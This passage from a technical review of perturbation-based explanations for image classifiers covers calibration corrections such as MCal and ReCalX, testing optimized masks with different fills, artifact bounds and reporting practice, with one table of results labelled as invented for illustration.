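The logits z are fixed numbers, so each entry of Wz + b is a linear function of W and b. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, meaning its graph never curves downwards, and it stays convex when its inputs are linear functions. Subtracting a linear term and averaging over pairs preserve convexity, so the loss is convex and the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. The best W and b are not unique, because adding the same amount to all corrected logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Convexity also doesn't guarantee that the target was the right one.

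The bias grows as more of the image is hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each hidden fraction. They tested this on three medical image datasets, using a ViT-B/16 and masking with black patches. The table gives the missingness bias in nats, averaged over the hidden fractions.

| Dataset | No correction | Mean-colour fill | Attention mask | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
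| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |

MCal cut the bias by a factor of 16 to 44. Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans and worse on the other two collections, but MCal had the advantage of a separate correction for each share, while the retrained model had to handle all of them. A single MCal correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

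A change in these class shares isn't always an error. If a black patch hides a tumour, a good model would predict "healthy" more often. This may be why attention masks, which add no fill, barely reduced the measured bias. MCal pushes the shares back towards those for complete pictures, whether the fill or the missing evidence changed them.

The tests of explanations have a related weakness. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence after MCal's correction. But MCal is trained to give the original answer from partial pictures, so confidence on them should rise even if the rankings stay the same.

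### Correcting only the confidence

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposes a weaker correction called ReCalX. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. ReCalX divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which depends on how much of the image is hidden. It fits one temperature for each range of hidden area, using the true labels of 200 photographs, each masked ten times per range.

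Without correction, ResNet-50 was badly calibrated on ImageNet with both zero and blur fills, with a maximum error of 0.42 for each. For a vision transformer, the error was 0.26 with zeros but 0.04 with blur. ReCalX reduced all four errors to below 0.02. An ordinary temperature fitted to complete photographs raised the transformer's error with zeros from 0.26 to 0.31.

Dividing by a temperature never changes the order of the classes. Decker and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, because the corrected model gives every picture the same label as the original model. It also means that the correction can't fix a wrong label, such as "crossword puzzle" for a bird photograph.

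The correction can still change which of two masks looks better. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit for robin is 4 higher than the other in a composite with a small hidden region and 5 higher in one with a large hidden region. The probabilities of robin are then 0.982 and 0.993. If the temperature is 1 for small regions and 2 for large ones, the second probability falls to 0.924 and the order reverses.

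ReCalX doesn't change which mask an optimizer selects if the optimizer fixes the mask's area and uses the logit as its score. All the composites have the same temperature, so the mask with the lowest logit before the correction still has the lowest logit after it, and any artifact in that mask remains.

### Whether it is still the model to be explained

Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a retrained network is only a surrogate for the original. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two are different models, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. That inference is reasonable for comparing attribution methods over a whole dataset, but much weaker for a single photograph, where two networks can assign the same label using different evidence.

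The objection doesn't apply if the changed model is the one people will use. A hospital that retrains its classifier on partly hidden scans and then deploys it can explain the deployed version directly. Someone auditing a model already in use doesn't have this option.

For an audit, the methods that keep the original weights stay closer to the model being audited. Layer masking gives the same answers as the original model on complete photographs, and ReCalX gives the same labels on all pictures. MCal can change labels, but auditors can switch it off for complete photographs. Matching the original model on complete photographs is necessary but not sufficient. The two small models A and B also agreed on all real data, yet they responded very differently when one feature changed. Each correction is one way of extending the model to partial pictures, and we cannot tell from complete photographs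 whether it is a good one.

Photographs with natural obstructions offer a better test. A photograph of a robin partly hidden by a leaf is a natural image, so the original model's score for it needs no correction. If the corrected model gives a similar score when a mask hides the same part of a clear photograph, the correction is working.

### Fitting MCal to an optimizer's composites

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal with LIME and SHAP, which hide random combinations of regions. An optimized mask is smooth, partly transparent and adapted to one photograph, so MCal's correction may not work for it if fitted to random black patches.

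Fitting the correction to composites from finished deletion runs would defeat the purpose. Each of those composites hides the robin, but MCal's target for it is still "robin". The correction would learn to predict "robin" for a lawn with a robin-shaped gap, and the optimizer would have to hide more and more of the image to lower the score.

A safer set pairs each photograph with a mask optimized for a different photograph. The masks have the right shapes, softness and fill, but their positions don't depend on the class of the photograph they cover, so they hide the object only some of the time. The best correction for that mixture estimates the probability of each class given what remains, which is close to the conditional ideal.

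The optimizer uses the correction at every step, so the set should include masks saved throughout each run. Making the masks takes 500 runs of 300 steps, or 150,000 steps in total. Applying each of the 500 finished masks to 100 photographs gives 50,000 composites. The intermediate masks add more composites, each requiring one classifier run.

For 1,000 ImageNet classes, W and b have 1,001,000 values, far too many to fit with 50,000 composites without strong regularization. Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal of W in such cases, which leaves 2,000 values. This version can rescale and shift each class's logit but cannot use one class's logit to correct another's.

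Using separate corrections for different amounts of hidden area causes another problem. The score jumps when a growing mask moves from one correction to the next, which can trap the optimizer at the boundary. Fixing the mask's area or interpolating between neighbouring corrections avoids the jump. The area alone may also be too crude a basis for choosing a correction, because a mask of 0.5 everywhere has the same average as one that completely hides half the picture.

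Even when well fitted, MCal receives only the logits, so if a faint pattern in the sky produces the same logits as hiding the robin's head, it treats both composites alike. It can correct a general tendency of grey or black fills to favour certain classes, but not the effect of a pattern that an optimizer has found for one picture. The corrected model therefore needs its own random-mask control, on photographs not used to fit the correction.

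The table compares the options for someone who already has a mask optimizer. Access to gradients is assumed throughout.

| Method | Further access needed | Cost | What is still unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainter such as LaMa or DeepFill | none | about 8 to 200 milliseconds per fill | painting errors, and objects rebuilt from traces at the border |
| Diffusion model | none | seconds per fill at 2022 speeds | the same, with results that depend on the random seed |
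| Dropped tokens or attention mask | inside of a vision transformer | about the same as a normal run | an incomplete set of patches, with patch-sized steps |
| Layer masking | every layer of a convolutional network | extra padding at each layer, no training | averages from the border, which fill small holes completely |
| Retraining on masked images | training data and the means to train | at least one full training run | masks or fills unlike those in training; the model itself is new |
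| MCal | logits for many pairs of pictures | seconds to fit, plus the runs that produce the pairs | the composite and the network's internal response to it |
| ReCalX | logits and labelled photographs | 2,000 composites for each range of hidden shares | the composite, the internal response and the order of the classes |

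## Testing a finished mask with other fills

The most direct way to check a mask made with any fill is to keep the mask fixed, replace the fill and compute the class score again. The optimizer does not run again, so it cannot adapt the mask to the new fill.

If a deletion mask keeps the score low with every fill, the cause is probably something that all the composites share, such as the missing content or the outline of the hidden region. A preservation mask that keeps the score high with every fill is stronger evidence, because many kinds of disturbance can lower the score of one class among 1,000, but few would raise it to 0.9 by accident.

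Disagreement between fills is harder to interpret than agreement. Suppose a preservation mask scores 0.95 with blur and 0.30 with grey. The blur may have supplied evidence that the mask left out, or the grey may have disturbed the classifier, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

Testing a mask with the fill used to optimize it favours the mask. The optimizer chose the mask for its score with that fill, so the score includes any gain specific to the fill, just as a model does better on its training data than on new data. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured the advantage of a matching fill for Shapley values. They computed the values with each of four fills and tested each version with all four. The version made with the same fill as the test won three of the tests and came a very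 close second in the other. When the test used a simple inpainting routine, the matching version scored 0.47 and the one made with the dataset mean scored 0.40, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0. Shapley values involve no search for a winning mask, so an optimized mask could gain more from a matching fill.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, object that changing the fill can bias a test, because an explanation's meaning depends on the original fill. The objection is fair if the mask is captioned "the region whose blurring lowers the score", since a grey fill tests a different claim. It is weaker if the caption is "the region the classifier uses", since that region should not depend on the fill.

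Where a mask is half-transparent, blending with grey can leave far more fine detail than variable-radius blur does at the same mask value, so a mask could fail the grey test simply because grey hides less. Thresholding the mask first avoids this, provided the original fill is retested with the thresholded mask.

### Three photographs under blur and grey

Trędowicz and colleagues ran this kind of test on SEAMS, their method for making preservation masks. SEAMS starts with one unrestricted number per pixel and makes all the numbers positive. It then divides them by their average, multiplies them by a budget α and caps them at 1. The average mask value therefore cannot exceed α.

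The optimizer adjusts the budget α along with the mask, starting from 0.25, and the loss includes a penalty of 2α. Raising the budget by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the loss, about as much as an error of 0.14 in the class probability, which the loss squares.

The composite combines the photograph x with a distorted copy d and a blurred copy b:

$$z=m\,x+a\,d+(1-m-a)\,b,\qquad a=\min(1-m,\alpha)$$

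A fully hidden pixel is a mixture of the distorted copy, with weight α, and the blurred copy, with weight 1 − α. For class-probability masks on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, the final budget averaged 0.017 over ten photographs. By the end of the run, the fill would therefore be about 98% blur, with less than 2% of the picture still visible on average.

Trędowicz and colleagues then replaced everything outside the finished masks with either neutral grey or a copy blurred at σ = 20, close to the fill used in the optimization. The table shows the class probability.

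| Photograph | Blur fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Carousel | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mean of ten photographs | 0.934 | 0.682 |

The spaniel and the coucal lost most of their score and account for about half of the total fall across the ten photographs, while the carousel lost nothing. The mean fall is therefore not typical of any of these three.

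Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the gap measures how much a mask relies on the coarse context that blur preserves. On this reading, the spaniel mask marks some decisive details, while the blur supplies the dog's colour and rough shape. They call the grey scores conservative lower bounds, which would be right if grey only removed information, but a flat background could also add evidence for or against a class.

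Alternatively, the visible pixels may be sufficient and the grey may disturb the model. For this reason, Brinner and Zarrieß had avoided uniform fills for a larger vision transformer. Sensitivity to grey also depends on training. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks and found that one trained with a modern augmentation recipe stayed confident in the right class even when mean-colour patches covered much of the picture, while the standard one did not.

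The carousel result shows that grey does not ruin every prediction, but it fits both explanations. The mask may contain enough evidence by itself, or grey may happen not to resemble a competing class in that picture.

Filling the hidden region with blurred copies of unrelated photographs could separate the two explanations. These fills are as soft as the spaniel photograph's own blur but have the wrong colours and layout. If the spaniel's probability stays near 0.93, it does not depend on the original photograph's coarse context, and flat grey is the likely problem. If it falls to about 0.34, the original blur was probably supplying evidence. A value in between would suggest that both effects matter.

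The test should use many unrelated photographs without dogs, because any single one could push the model towards another class. It should record the spaniel logit as well as the probability. Cutting out the whole dog by hand and placing it on grey would be a useful check. A low score would suggest that the grey is responsible, because the whole dog would still be visible.

Both experiments also need the score of a picture that contains only the fill. If ViT-S/16 gave the fully blurred coucal a probability of 0.60, the mask would have raised it by only 0.40, to 1.00.

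### Blur masks on 5,000 photographs

Fong and Vedaldi ran an earlier and larger transfer test in 2017. They took deletion masks optimized with blur for GoogLeNet, smoothed them further and converted them to on/off masks, using thresholds from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Higher thresholds hid more of the picture. They then applied the masks to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with constant, noise and blur fills.

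The average class probability fell quickly with all three fills as the threshold rose. The masks' effect therefore did not depend entirely on blur, or on half-transparent values and fine patterns, which smoothing and thresholding would have destroyed. This is good evidence that many of the masks covered regions that mattered to GoogLeNet.

However, the average can hide photographs where the fills disagree, such as those of the spaniel and the carousel. If the masks worked with all three fills on 4,000 photographs but only with blur on the other 1,000, all three average curves would still fall. Counting the photographs on which every fill lowers the score would reveal the 1,000 exceptions.

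The test also doesn't compare the masks with random ones. A constant or noisy patch can lower a score even when it covers unimportant background, and raising the threshold hides more of the picture in any case. Fong and Vedaldi normalize all three curves by the score of the fully blurred image, so the constant and noise curves aren't normalized by the scores of images fully covered with those fills.

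### Estimating how much of the drop is an artifact

Some researchers have tried to separate the effect of lost information from that of artifacts by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. If accuracy falls much more in the first case, the fill alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Brocki and Chung turned this idea into a bound on the artifacts. They ranked pixels with four gradient-based methods and measured how far ResNet-50's accuracy fell as blur replaced them. Let F be the accumulated loss of accuracy when the most important pixels go first, and U the loss when the least important go first. Each has a part due to lost information (I) and a part due to artifacts (A):

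$$F=F_I+F_A,\qquad U=U_I+U_A$$

To estimate the artifacts, they also applied each ranking to a different photograph, after shifting it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. A borrowed ranking says nothing about which pixels matter in the new photograph, so both orders should remove about the same information. Writing F′ and U′ for the losses with borrowed rankings, the information parts cancel and F′ − U′ is roughly F_A − U_A. Since U_A cannot exceed U, it follows that

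$$F_A\le U+F'-U'$$

Accuracy losses were added up until blur had replaced 40% of the pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, had a total loss of 0.173, an average drop in accuracy of about 43 percentage points over that range. At most 0.010 of this total came from artifacts. A random ranking had a total loss of 0.081, with up to 0.030 from artifacts. Even with the largest possible correction for artifacts, all four methods removed more information than the random ranking did.

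The bound is unsafe for optimized masks because it assumes that artifacts are not specific to one image. Brocki and Chung justify this assumption by contrasting their artifacts with adversarial ones, which come from optimization, but a mask optimizer can produce adversarial artifacts. Suppose a mask lowers the robin score with a pattern that works only in one sky. On another photograph the pattern has no effect, so F′ − U′ is close to zero and the bound reduces to U. If U is small, the formula attributes nearly the whole drop to lost information, although the pattern caused it.

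### A fill that continues the surroundings

Rong and colleagues designed a fill that makes the hidden region hard to find, so that its position reveals less about the class. To measure how much the position can reveal, they trained a ResNet-18 on only the binary masks that attribution methods produced for CIFAR-10 images. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

Noisy linear imputation fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. When neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the method solves the equations for all hidden pixels together. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

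For example, if two hidden pixels in a single row lie between visible pixels with values of 180 and 90, each must equal the average of its two neighbours, so their values are 150 and 120. In a photograph, before noise is added, the fill is a smooth surface whose values stay within the range of the visible pixels around it. Unlike a grey fill, it has no sharp step at the border, but it carries the surrounding colours into the hole.

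Rong and colleagues used this fill in a test called ROAD, for "remove and debias". They ranked eight attribution methods under the two removal orders, without retraining. The rankings from the two orders were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with a fixed colour, but had a correlation of 0.58 with the new fill.

The new fill also made retraining on the altered images, as in ROAR, largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. With a fixed colour, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. More consistent rankings may still be wrong, but they depend less on the test's settings.

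Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS masks with ROAD's fill. In each of 100 photographs, they kept the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest and recorded the class probability. They also scored each mask on a network that had not been used to make it.

| Pixels kept | Scored on ViT-S/16 | Scored on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask made for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask made for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
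| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Central box | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The masks keep most of their effect on the other network, so they probably don't work only by exploiting one network's peculiarities. But ViT-S/16 did no better with its own masks than with ConvNeXt-Tiny's, so the test is little help in identifying evidence specific to ViT-S/16.

Randomly scattered pixels sample the whole picture, so ROAD's interpolation rebuilds much of it, whereas a central box leaves a large area to estimate. This gives scattered masks an advantage over compact ones, so random pixels are not a fair control for a smooth mask.

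A sparse mask also selects less than the 10% budget. In another comparison, shortening the optimization from 500 steps to 50 raised the ROAD score from 73.1% to 79.6%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer runs produce sparser masks, which leave more of the top 10% without a meaningful ranking.

### Forty ways to compare the same methods

The fill also affects which explanation method appears best. Blücher and colleagues ranked several attribution methods with 40 versions of the removal test, one for each combination of five fills, four sizes of image region and two ResNet-50 networks. The fills were the dataset mean, a colour from the same image, content from a random training photograph, simple inpainting and a diffusion model.

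The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most influential regions were removed first and 23 when the least influential were removed first. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients ranked first when the removed regions were filled with content from training photographs and last when the diffusion model filled them. Both tests removed the most influential regions first.

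One experiment measured how much of the original class probability remained after random regions were hidden. Changing the fill affected this score most, typically moving it by 0.188. Changing the number of regions moved it by 0.074, the network by 0.055 and the shape of the regions by 0.037.

They propose subtracting one removal order from the other. Let R be the average class probability as random regions disappear, M the average when the most influential go first and L the average when the least influential do. The improvements over random removal are R − M and L − R, so their sum is

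$$(R-M)+(L-R)=L-M$$

The random score, R, cancels in the combined measure. This matters because a harsh fill makes R small, which limits R − M. If R is 0.2, for example, R − M cannot exceed 0.2 however good the ranking is. The combined measure reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

Picard and colleagues tested the combined measure with more attribution methods and other fills, and found that it did not fully remove the disagreement. Duan et al. (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-Based Explanations*, also report that earlier attempts at consistent evaluation did no better than baselines on more varied models and datasets. The combined measure is a useful improvement, but the choice of fill still matters whichever single score is used.

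Agreement between fills can also be misleading. Picard and colleagues found that rankings were much more stable across fills when they started with only the fill and restored the important pixels than when they removed those pixels from the photograph. But about 80% of the restoration score came from pictures far outside the training distribution. A preservation mask that keeps 2% of a photograph produces such a picture, so its score needs to be compared with those of random masks even if several fills agree.

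### The tests in order

For a single mask, the following sequence puts the cheapest checks first.

1. Record the class score and predicted label for the original photograph. Keep both the logit and the probability.
2. Run the classifier on each fill alone, as in the full-blur check. Noisy linear imputation has no full-fill score, because it needs some visible pixels.
3. Threshold the mask and apply it with at least three fills, including the one used to make it. Blur, a flat colour and noisy linear imputation are a good set because they have different weaknesses.
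4. Repeat the test with random masks of equal area and similar smoothness, separately for each fill.
5. Run the optimizer again with a second seed and put the new mask through the same tests. If the optimizer involves no randomness, change the starting mask instead.
6. Inspect the composites at full size, especially along the mask's border. Then hide only a band a few pixels wide along that border. If the band causes most of the drop, move it slightly off the object's outline. A drop that persists suggests that the new edge is responsible, while one that disappears suggests that the classifier uses the real outline.

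The table shows invented results for a deletion mask that hides 15% of the robin photograph. The optimizer used blur as the fill, and the probability before masking is 0.92.

| Fill | Fill alone | Finished mask | Median of 100 random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 20 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Dataset mean | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Noisy linear imputation | not defined | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Black | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

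The mask lowers the score with every fill, but random masks filled with black also lower it sharply. Blur and linear imputation give the clearest contrast with random masks. Linear imputation is the more useful test because the optimizer never used it. If the score with linear imputation had been 0.80 instead of 0.18, the mask's effect would have depended heavily on the type of fill.

### What to report

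Small, unreported settings can change the result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly change explanation methods' scores. It proposes ranking the methods across many settings rather than one.

Reproducing a test requires a full definition of the blur, and *FRInGe* (2026) gives a good example. It replaces each pixel with the average over a square window around it. The window's width is a tenth of the image's shorter side, rounded down to a whole number, then increased by one if even, with a minimum of 3 pixels. This gives a width of 23 pixels for a 224-pixel image and 51 for a 518-pixel one, so the blur keeps about the same strength relative to the image. The paper also uses a Gaussian blur for another metric.

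| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Perturbation operator | blending with a fixed fill, variable-radius blur or another rule |
| Sigma | the standard deviation in pixels, the kernel size and the software |
| Colour | red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, before preprocessing |
| Noise scale | the distribution, mean and standard deviation, any clipping, and whether the noise is fixed or fresh |
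| Blending rule | which mask value keeps a pixel, and any threshold |
| Image size | the size at which the fill was applied, and any later resizing |

These details apply to the test fills as well as the original one. For the robin mask, a complete entry could read: "We optimized a deletion mask on a 224 by 224 image by blending the image with a copy blurred at σ = 20, using a 161-pixel kernel. A mask value of 1 keeps the pixel. We thresholded the mask at 0.5, which hid 15% of the image. The robin probability was 0.92 for the original image, 0.12 with the same blur, 0.21 with dataset-mean grey (124, 116, 104) and 0.18 with noisy linear imputation (noise 0.1)."
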